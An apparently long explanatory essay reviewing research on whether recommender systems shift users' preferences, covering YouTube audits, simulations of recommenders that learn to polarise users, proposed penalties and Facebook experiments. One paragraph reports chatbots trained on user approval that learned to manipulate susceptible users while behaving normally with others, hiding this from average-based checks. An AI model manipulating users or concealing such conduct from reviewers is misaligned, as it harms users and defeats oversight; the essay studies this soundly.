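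The homepages reflected the training. The first suggestion was a very right-wing video for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts and a very left-wing video for 58% of the very left-wing accounts. Following the suggestions for 20 steps made little difference. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average score of the partisan videos shown to the very right-wing accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and for the very left-wing accounts it moved from −0.75 to −0.79.

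Haroon and colleagues found that the share of suggestions from channels earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel. But the list of problematic categories includes "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as "QAnon", so encountering one of these channels does not necessarily mean encountering dangerous content.

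Haroon's audit suggested that YouTube leaned to the right, since even sock puppets trained on equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing video got mostly right-wing suggestions. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the opposite result from an experiment with 360 bots. One possible reason is that the bots had their own Google accounts, while Haroon's sock puppets were not signed in. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single audit for the direction of the slant.

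The audits above mostly measure political slant, whereas Lanier worries more about bad temper. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, built accounts that chose videos expressing a particular emotion. Accounts that chose anger or grievance were recommended more of it, and the effect grew as they kept choosing such videos. But recommendations that ignored the account's history often matched the emotion better than personalised ones. YouTube may therefore be recommending what people generally watch after an angry video, without having learned much about the individual.

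An account that always clicks the top suggestion behaves very differently from a person, so Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) modelled their bots on real viewers in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used 125 histories of 120 videos each, taken from the browsing records of a large US panel. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed, respectively, YouTube's top suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion and a random homepage suggestion.

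On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a moderate viewer had watched. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90.

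This agrees with what YouTube officials told the newspaper in 2019. They said their own tests showed that people who watched an extreme video usually got more moderate suggestions next, but they refused to share the data. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023, after YouTube had changed the system to reduce what it called borderline content, and the test can no longer be repeated on the 2016 system.

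Their design also treats the person's preferences as given. If somebody chooses more extreme videos than YouTube currently suggests, the experiment attributes the difference to the person. But that person may have spent years on YouTube before the records began, and earlier recommendations may have helped to form the preference. The bots show that the recommender was not steering heavy viewers of far-right videos towards more extreme ones at the time, but not how those viewers acquired their tastes.

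### Twenty-three minutes with a slanted recommender

Bots have no opinions to change, so experiments with people are needed to complement the audits. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each next video from four suggestions, for up to five videos. They watched for 23 minutes on average.

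For a random half of the participants, two of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video and two took the other. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the other. The researchers asked participants about their views about a week beforehand and again straight afterwards.

The slanted suggestions raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. If everybody had clicked at random, the slant would have produced a difference of about 12 points. People's opinions hardly moved. Most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

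The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which was on the minimum wage. Conservatives shown slanted suggestions ended up 0.03 more conservative than those shown balanced ones, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. These effects may be real, but they did not appear in the second experiment, which covered the same issue.

In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became steadily more extreme and others stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference, though moderates moved slightly towards whichever side they watched. At least within one sitting, this result gives no support to social judgment theory's suggestion that a series of small steps could lead people a long way.

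Some participants may have noticed that their options leaned one way, since people in a separate test did better than chance at guessing a video's politics from its thumbnail and other details. People might notice less on YouTube itself, where no survey prompts them to think about politics.

Liu and colleagues cannot rule out an effect over months or years, or in a small group of susceptible people. The YouTube suggestions they used were also not personalised. They cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Together these results make it unlikely that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. They are less informative about somebody like Cain, who watched for years and was lonely and unhappy when he began.

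### Sessions and satisfaction

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) addressed some of the shortcuts in YouTube's method. They trained a music recommender at VK, a Russian social media company, to maximise the reward from a whole listening session, with 1 point for a like and 0.1 for playing a track to the end. Chen and colleagues corrected only for the current recommendation, while this team also corrected for several later ones. Their recommender did better than models trained to predict the next track, but only in estimates from recorded data, not with live listeners.

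The team also trained a model of how listeners respond. Before recommending a track, the system can use this model to simulate the rest of the session several times and pick the track with the best predicted total. This is much closer to planning a route for the user than anything Chen and colleagues described. But the plan is still short, because with the team's discount factor of 0.9, a like ten tracks later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a like fifty tracks later for 0.5%.

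A recommender that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimise for the long term. Matveev and colleagues point out that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to make recommendations agree with a separate ranking model, not to raise long-term reward. To judge whether a system has an incentive to change people, critics therefore need to know what it rewards and over what period, which companies seldom disclose.

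Other researchers want to replace watch time with what users say about their experience. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to how few people answer questionnaires. Most methods therefore estimate satisfaction from clicks and viewing, the same signals that questionnaires were supposed to improve on. Better data on satisfaction would help a recommender avoid videos that people watch and later regret. But the recommender could still raise reported satisfaction by changing viewers' tastes, because a viewer who has come to like whatever YouTube recommends will also report being satisfied.

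## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift users' preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made perhaps the best-known argument that a recommender would learn to change its users. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about controlling artificial intelligence, he considers an algorithm designed to maximise clicks. He argues that it would do better to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than to look for items they already like. Predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click, and he thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he later claimed in his BBC Reith Lectures that such algorithms were better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

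Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from the same passage and compare the problem to the observer effect, in which measuring something disturbs it. But predictability alone would not help an algorithm maximise clicks, because someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable and never clicks. The change must also make clicks more likely. Since a short-sighted system is not rewarded for later clicks, Russell's argument requires a system that is, or a training process that rewards them indirectly.

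*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of the passage. Its writer accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell says, but doubts that existing ones do. The writer argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be undetectable amid the noise, or tiny compared with the gain from finding what they already like. The writer also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about a channel they had never heard of.

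### How far ahead a recommender has to look

An invented example illustrates the conditions the argument depends on. A feed can show calm or sensational items. Calm items average 0.60 clicks per view. Sensational items average 0.50 at first, but each exposure increases the user's taste for them and raises that average by 0.05, up to 0.90.

| View | Calm item earns | Sensational item earns | Calm total | Sensational total |
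|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 6.00 | 7.20 |

A short-sighted system keeps showing calm items because it expects 0.60 clicks from the next calm item and 0.50 from a sensational one. A system that plans ten views ahead switches to sensational items because it expects 7.2 clicks from them and 6.0 from calm ones. The first two sensational views lose 0.15 clicks relative to calm ones, and the fourth and fifth gain the same amount, so the totals are equal after five views. A system will therefore shift the user only if it plans at least six views ahead. If it discounts later clicks with no fixed cutoff, it switches once the discount factor γ is above about 0.68.

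If sensational items start at 0.62 instead, a short-sighted system shows them immediately because they are already the better choice. Each view increases the user's taste for them, and after six views the items reach 0.90. The user has changed in the same direction as before, although the system never took future clicks into account. The same shift can also start by chance. If a sensational item starts at 0.50, three random showings raise it to 0.65, and a short-sighted system that detects the improvement will keep showing such items.

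The planner learned to shift users' preferences, because it chose sensational items for the clicks they could bring later. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, but as a side effect. Even knowing a system's training objective does not always tell us which of the two has happened.

### Short-sighted systems that behave as if they planned

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined how a change in training can undo the protection that short-sightedness provides. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Hard-to-predict users might leave, or the users who stay might change. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive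 to cause such a shift hidden when the system behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

In the researchers' simplest test of a reinforcement-learning system, a program either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point, much as showing a sensational item early loses clicks now and earns more later. Permanent cooperation averages 0 points per step and permanent defection averages −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so that the program counted only its immediate reward, and it learned to defect.

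They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they multiplied. With large populations, the programs often cooperated in the end, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Companies' year-long trials of rival feeds could select among the feeds in a similar way.

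Even without selection, Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ set to 0. The program tended to repeat itself, so its cooperative actions mostly followed earlier cooperation, which led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it changed both the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The changes were faster only when accuracy was above 60%, and less accurate recommenders changed their users less with population-based training than without it. The experiment shows that a different training method can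 increase the change in users while the stated goal stays the same. It cannot show that real readers change, because the researchers wrote that change into the rules.

### Polarising users in order to please them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that explicitly plan ahead. They say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. This is a good test of whether a recommender has learned to change users, and it is stricter than checking whether users have changed. But nobody can train YouTube's recommender in such a world, so the test is mostly useful in simulations.

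In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning system recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

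The system learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training. Centrists did not respond to provocation under the simulation's rules, and the system showed them centrist articles.

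The strategy is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble, since it makes people more partisan by showing them the other side. It also gains fewer clicks than one might expect. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks on average. Even if provocation raised the user's click rate to the 75% limit, the last 15 articles would produce 15 × 0.75 = 11.25, and the earlier phases would have to make up the difference.

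Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the system with a crude alternative that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful one. The alternative earned similar rewards, though its random choices must have polarised users a little too. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy even though a safer one was almost as good. The result also suggests that a company might be able to give up tampering without losing much.

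### Carroll's simulated users

The most complete simulation is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022). The paper, which Russell co-wrote, is more cautious than his book. It says how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

A user's taste in this simulation is a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing, and so is each type of item. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that matches the user's taste exactly scores 1, an item 60° away scores 0.5, and one in the opposite direction scores −1. The recommender offers a slate, which is a mixture of items, and the user picks one:

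P(item) ∝ (item's share of the slate) × exp(β × engagement)

The number β sets how consistently people follow their tastes. At β = 0 they pick at random from the slate, and when β is high they nearly always pick something close to what they like.

Users' tastes then shift according to a model that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect it to keep offering what is most common in it now. Someone whose feed is full of football therefore has a reason to become fond of football.

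Most users start with tastes near 130°. The researchers set β to 1 for people whose tastes are at 80° and to 4 for those at 270°. With an evenly mixed slate, a user at 80° would average about 0.45 engagement per choice and a user at 270° about 0.86. The averages differ only because the second user chooses more consistently. A recommender that moves people to 270° therefore gains from their predictability, as Russell described.

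Real platforms record users' clicks but not their tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer tastes from logs. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, each containing ten slates and the user's choices. The network estimates the user's current taste, and the formula above uses that estimate to predict the next choice. Training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.

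The slate strongly affects this inference. Suppose 80% of a slate is cooking and 20% is politics, and a user picks politics half the time. A user with no preference would pick politics 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. This user's odds are even, so their taste must multiply the odds by four. A system that used only the clicks would infer that the user liked both equally.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it offer a slate, use the network to predict the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. It still worked fairly well when the assumed formula for how users choose was moderately wrong. It does need some formula, because clicks alone may not distinguish people with mild tastes who choose carefully from people with strong tastes who choose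 carelessly.

### Short-sighted and long-horizon training compared

Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders by the same method, one short-sighted (γ = 0) and the other long-horizon (γ = 0.99). The long-horizon recommender moved most users to the predictable region around 270°, far from where they began, and obtained 31% more engagement. The short-sighted one pushed users in the same direction, but much less strongly. Like the feed in which sensational items start at 0.62, it caused some drift without planning.

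Judging whether a shift is bad is harder than detecting it. Carroll and colleagues chose two "safe" comparisons rather than trying to say which tastes people should have. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which they call natural preference shifts. They then asked how well the items the user actually chose would have suited each set of preferences. If a user's enjoyment of each chosen item is 0.9 but would have been only 0.2 with a random feed, the distance is 0.7 per item.

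The penalty subtracts both distances from engagement:

score = E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eᵣ)

E is engagement under the user's current preferences, E₀ under their initial ones and Eᵣ under those a random feed would produce. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalty. If both are 1/3, the score simplifies to (E + E₀ + Eᵣ)/3, which gives the three terms equal weight, as the researchers did.

The table gives average totals per simulated user, with small differences in the sums due to rounding.

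| Recommender | Current preferences (E) | Initial preferences (E₀) | Random-feed preferences (Eᵣ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty scored best on engagement alone, but its users, with their original preferences, would have got nothing from what they ended up choosing. With the penalty, it shifted users' preferences much less and had by far the highest sum.

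The penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is very large in an industry where engineers publish gains of less than 1%. The loss was only about 8% compared with the ordinary short-sighted recommender, so a company that had never adopted long-horizon training would lose less. Oddly, the items in the last row suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, which means the recommender was partly serving people as they used to be.

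These results come from training on the simulated users directly. A company could not safely test a manipulative recommender on the public, so the researchers repeated the training using only their inferred model of users. The penalised recommender still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the manipulative one. The model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly but more than doubled the manipulative recommender's sum, so a safety check based on the model could make such a recommender look better than it is. The overestimate may have arisen because the manipulative recommender took users into situations that were rare in the logs.

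### Whether the simulations resemble real feeds

The simulated users' preferences can change because researchers wrote rules that change them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning's incentive to manipulate users would lead to manipulation, and that this may not happen in other settings. The simulations are good evidence that training can find a way to increase engagement by shifting people's preferences if one exists, but they cannot show that it does. Liu and colleagues' experiments with slanted video suggestions, which hardly moved people's opinions, indicate that real political attitudes are much harder to change than simulated preferences, at least in a single sitting.

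The "natural" baseline is also open to dispute. A random feed favours whatever people upload most, and without a recommender, people would find things through friends, search engines and television. Carroll and colleagues chose the random feed as a substitute for an ideal they could not simulate, in which users have access to all content and full control over how their tastes develop. Using this baseline can also penalise welcome changes. If a recommender introduces someone to an obscure composer whose music they come to love, the penalty still applies because their tastes have departed from what a random feed would have produced.

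The planning horizon matters most for Russell's claim. YouTube's published system, which has a window of 4 to 10 hours, could in principle learn to make the investment in the worked example if all six views happened in one evening, but not if they were spread over weeks. According to the forum discussion of Russell's passage, Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications. This implies some planning, but the paper on it doesn't show that a short-sighted method would have done worse. The companies don't publish enough for anyone to tell how far ahead their current systems plan.

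Recommenders with a short horizon are less likely to learn manipulation, but they can still have side effects. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated recommenders that companies might plausibly use, none of them designed to steer users over time. They retrained the recommenders periodically on data that began with real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. When users' tendency to follow recommendations was fixed, at any level, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time under every recommender.

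The cause of the narrowing is less clear. When simulated users followed recommendations more often, the initial level of variety changed much more than its later decline did. The users were also assumed to make their own choices partly from popular items and items they had chosen before, so some of the narrowing may come from that assumption.

Content creators can add to the drift. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which users' opinions respond to friends and recommended content, while creators adjust their content to suit their audiences. A recommender that always matches users with the closest available opinion causes the creators to form clusters. Making the recommender account for users' social networks reduces the clustering but also lowers satisfaction, defined as how close the content users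 see is to their opinions.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to train recommenders to maximise only the user's immediate response. This removes the direct incentive to change users' preferences, but in Carroll's simulation it produced 24% less engagement than long-horizon training, and preferences still drifted. It also rules out useful planning, such as showing an introductory video that makes a later one enjoyable.

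The cooperation test showed that keeping a system short-sighted also takes some care. Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner between separate copies of its environment so that any investment it makes benefits another learner. This brought cooperation down to nearly normal levels in most versions of the test, but it did not work well in their news recommender.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way for a recommender to plan ahead without gaining from changes in users' preferences. It classes preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A path-specific objective counts every effect of a recommendation on later engagement except effects that pass through preferences. To calculate it, the system assumes that the user's preferences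 will develop as they would have after a default recommendation.

Suppose the default in the worked example is a calm item. The system then scores every future sensational view at 0.50, because calm items would not have increased the user's taste for sensational ones. Ten sensational views score 5.0 and ten calm ones score 6.0, so the system keeps showing calm items. But if sensational items start at 0.62, ten views score 6.2 and the system shows them. The user's taste for them then grows exactly as it would with a short-sighted recommender.

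Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the incentive to change preferences without adding an incentive to preserve them. It is therefore safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that they are unlikely to go badly wrong without deliberate pressure. They compare something stable in this sense to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but proving this is an unsolved problem.

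Calculating the objective is also difficult. An experiment can give people a new feed and count their clicks, but it cannot keep their tastes as the old feed would have left them, because the new feed shapes those tastes too. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers need a model of how preferences change. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with systems that score recommendations against a fixed model of the user. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed designed for their earlier interests.

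A company could instead ask people how they want to change. One user might want to learn to enjoy longer films, and another to become less absorbed in politics. This comes closer to Carroll's ideal of users who control their own development than a random feed does, and engineers wouldn't have to decide which preferences are good. But it takes effort, and few people answer even short questionnaires about videos. Users' answers may also reflect how the feed has already changed them. Asking early and keeping the answers would reduce this problem, but it would also hold people to wishes they may have outgrown for good reasons.

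### The bedtime reminders that kept people up

A field experiment in China provides some evidence that a real recommender can pick up a lasting change from a brief intervention. In spring 2022, a short-video app with more than 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the app ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

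*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed 200,000 users, half of them from the treated group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. Eight weeks after the campaign, the difference was still 3.6%. Total use rose by 2.18% at first, about two minutes a day for a typical user, and stayed around 1% higher for six more weeks.

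Luo and colleagues think the campaign's reminders accidentally gave the recommender new data about users' preferences. Before the campaign, the app may have shown some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and it showed them too few to detect the error. The app adjusted to the new data, and for the following eight weeks treated users' feeds contained relatively more games, anime and sport, and less news, books and cars. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

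The researchers inferred this relearning from what the app showed. Some people may instead have stayed up later that week, acquired the habit, and so given the recommender different data. Luo and colleagues argue against explanations based only on users, partly because time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same. But one of their tests is inconclusive. They expected feeds to change most for people whose interest in celebrities the app was least certain about. The estimates followed that pattern but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from people who saw a reminder, one video of less than thirty seconds raised their late-night use by 93%.

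Even if the explanation is right, the app may have changed people's habits without changing their tastes. Luo and colleagues believe it learned preferences users already had. In the worked example, this would be a user whose true click rate for sensational items was 0.65 all along, though the system had estimated 0.50. A user whose taste grew from 0.50 to 0.65 would leave much the same record afterwards. The company had publicly set out to reduce late-night use, so the increase was an unintended side effect. It also required no long-term planning by the algorithm.

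### Chatbots trained on approval

Krueger and colleagues point out that the same incentive can arise whenever human feedback trains a system, since one way to get better ratings is to make people easier to satisfy. Chatbots are an obvious case. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users excessively, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Flattery mostly exploits a preference people already have, so this was not clearly a preference shift. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the incentive more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) by training chatbots on simulated users' approval. The chatbots learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to pick them out and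 behaved normally with nearly everyone else, so a company that checked only average conversations could easily miss the problem.

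## Facebook's experiments on emotion and on political attitudes

Facebook can alter the feeds of a random group of users and compare that group with another, which tests on real people what researchers had to assume in the simulations. The company tested effects on mood for one week in January 2012, and effects on political attitudes for three months around the 2020 US presidential election.

### A week of missing posts

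Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, ran the first of these experiments and wrote it up with two researchers from Cornell University. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) asked whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts, as they do in person.

The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Researchers hid a share of friends' positive posts from some people's feeds and a share of negative posts from others'. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words, so a post could be both. Each time someone opened the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a chance of between 10% and 90% of being left out, depending on the user. A hidden post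 stayed on the friend's own page and might appear in the feed the next time. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so each group had its own control group, which had a matching share of posts hidden at random.

Kramer and his colleagues then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote that week.

| Posts withheld | Change in positive words per 1,000 written | Change in negative words per 1,000 written |
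|---|---|---|
| Positive | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Negative | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The participants wrote about 200 words each during the week. At that rate, a user shown fewer positive posts would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of cheerfulness to about the 49th. The paper gives an effect size of 0.001 for the increase in negative words, but this looks like a misprint, because the test statistic implies about 0.01.

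People also wrote less, by 3.3% when Facebook withheld positive posts and by 0.3% when it withheld negative ones. The paper describes the study as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. On this evidence, a company that wanted its users to post more would keep showing them positive posts, which is some evidence against Lanier's view that engagement algorithms favour fear and anger. But writing posts is only one kind of engagement, and people may still scroll for longer through bad news.

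### What a word count can measure

The program counts words without regard to context, so "not happy" and a sarcastic "great" both add to the positive total. Such errors would mostly add noise to the results, and the researchers cite earlier work in which the counts agreed with people's reports of their own well-being. A more serious problem is that the counts measure what people wrote, not what they felt. Someone whose feed no longer shows weddings and holidays may be as cheerful as before but find it awkward to post good news. Or a friend's post about a football match may prompt a user to write about the match too, using words like "great" and "love", without any change in mood.

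Kramer and his colleagues argue that copying friends' words cannot explain the whole result, because hiding negative posts led people to use more positive words. This is a fair answer, but it does not rule out that people felt awkward posting in a different mood from their friends, which would affect both positive and negative words. A short questionnaire about mood would have helped, though it would also have alerted people to the study.

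Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week in September 2014 without altering their feeds. They found that people had tended to see more negative posts than usual before writing a negative one. However, friends often react to the same events, so it is hard to separate contagion from shared bad news in this kind of study.

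### Secret influence and consent

The summary of the Facebook paper says that people come to feel their friends' emotions "without their awareness", and critics took this as a confession. In *Ten Arguments*, Lanier treats the study as almost a boast that Facebook could make people unhappy without their knowing why.

Participants in Facebook's emotion experiment did not know that the company had altered their feeds, because nobody told them. But the researchers never asked whether they noticed a difference in the feed or in their own mood. The paper says that emotional contagion leads people to experience the same emotions "without their awareness", but this claim comes from laboratory research, and the experiment did not test it.

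The small size of the effect is a better reason to doubt strong interpretations of the study. Facebook withheld up to 90% of one kind of emotional post, a much larger intervention than most changes to a ranking formula, and this changed only about one in a thousand of the words users wrote. Even so, *Digital emotional regulation paradox*, a 2025 paper on social media and resilience, cites the study as highlighting the "powerful influence" of feeds on emotional states.

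Kramer and his colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They estimate that even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Lanier uses the same reasoning about his one percent, but the average effect per person is still tiny. That average could hide a bigger effect on a few people, such as those already depressed. Kramer and his colleagues do not examine this possibility or report whether the change in emotional words outlasted the week.

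The public argument was mostly about consent. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme for research on human subjects because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma (2014), noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on such research. He stood by the decision to publish, but was concerned that the company's practices might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

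Kramer later explained on Facebook that the company had worried friends' negativity might keep people away from the site. If so, Facebook mainly cared about whether people visited, and it measured changes in their mood because these might affect visits.

### Three altered feeds in the 2020 election

Facebook asked users' permission for its 2020 experiments through invitations at the top of their feeds. Academics from several universities designed the studies with researchers at the company, now called Meta. Participants answered surveys before and after the election without knowing which version of the feed they had. The altered feeds ran from late September to late December.

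Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, led two of the studies. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes one, in which a random group got a chronological feed. In the other, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed every reshared post. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ranked lower any posts from friends, pages and groups that a Facebook classifier placed on the user's own political side.

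| Change to the feed | Participants | What people saw | Use and engagement | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content and more from moderate friends | Much less time on both platforms | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources | Fewer clicks and reactions | No significant change |
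| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share of 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group | No significant change in time; fewer interactions with like-minded posts | No significant change |

The chronological feed experiment gives the clearest evidence that ranking changes behaviour. When their feeds were chronological rather than ranked by the algorithm, people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, according to Fortune (2023). The engineers work to increase time on the platform, so this effect of ranking is intended. The researchers found no significant difference, however, in political knowledge, positions on issues, or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one).

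Removing reshares lowered participants' knowledge of the news by 0.07 standard deviations. R Street, a Washington think tank, reports an estimate that reshares made up 25% of the posts Facebook users saw. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshares spread some misinformation but inform people on balance, because more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. He and his colleagues are less sure that the result would hold for all Facebook users.

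In Nyhan's experiment, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts on a typical day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the treated group saw 255, of which 92 were from like-minded sources. Posts from the other side filled only part of the gap, making up 27.9% of the treated group's feed compared with 20.7% of the control group's. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled the rest of the gap. The treated group also saw slightly less uncivil language.

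Treated users saw fewer like-minded posts and so interacted with them less in total, but they were more likely to interact with each one they saw. Nyhan and colleagues attribute the higher rate to people's tendency to seek out material they find agreeable. The ranking system may also contribute. If it moves all like-minded posts down, the ones that still reach the top are those with the highest predicted engagement.

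Seven of the eight main measures of attitude moved by 0.03 standard deviations or less. The eighth, which combined vote choice with opinions of the candidates, moved by 0.056 towards *greater* partisan consistency, but this was not statistically significant. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge. None of their 272 estimates was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

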